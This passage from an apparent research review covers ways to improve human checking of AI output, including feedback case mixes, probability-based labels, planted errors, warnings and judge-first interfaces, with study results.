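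An organisation can choose which cases to use for feedback. Epping and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on the 290 people who labelled blood cells in their platform experiment. In some groups, one in five of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, the same share as in the work itself. In the others, half did. The even mix reduced the number of missed cancerous cells but increased false alarms.

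Changing how people answered also helped. The researchers asked some of them for a probability instead of yes or no, and used the feedback images to correct for their tendency to guess too low. When the researchers corrected each person's answers and then the group's average, the pooled labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for pooled yes-or-no labels, and false alarms were only about 3%. Correcting only each person's answers made the results worse. These people labelled images from scratch, so the result may not fully apply to people checking an AI's answers.

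An employer can also plant known errors in the work, so that errors are less rare and the employer can spot careless checking. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this helps in visual search, but it didn't study the review of AI output. The employer could also reward reviewers for the share of planted errors they find, which doesn't shrink as the AI improves. However, planted errors take time to check, and they would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. If the real mistakes are systematic, planting random ones would train reviewers to look for the wrong thing.

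Warnings are easy to add, but their measured effect varies between experiments. They can also backfire. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model. People may also ignore general warnings. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which respondents disliked general warnings and preferred specific advice to check the results. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. This is compatible with the earlier finding that two-thirds of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, since people who sometimes check may not do so every time.

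Another option is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this but didn't test it. They cite 2021 research in which interfaces that made people think first reduced over-reliance. The German screening alerts and the skin-disease experiment already used this order, but neither study compared it with showing the AI's answer first. Judging first takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so most of the time saved is lost unless people do it only for a sample of cases.

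Showing people an AI's evidence without its verdict may be cheaper. Shi and colleagues report that people in an earlier fact-checking study relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Organisations can also give people and AI separate parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this, and the average gain could be due to chance.

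Shi and colleagues want future trials to include answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because a router may never send those to a person. They also want trials to record how long raters take, since raters in their study often took much longer with AI help without becoming more accurate.
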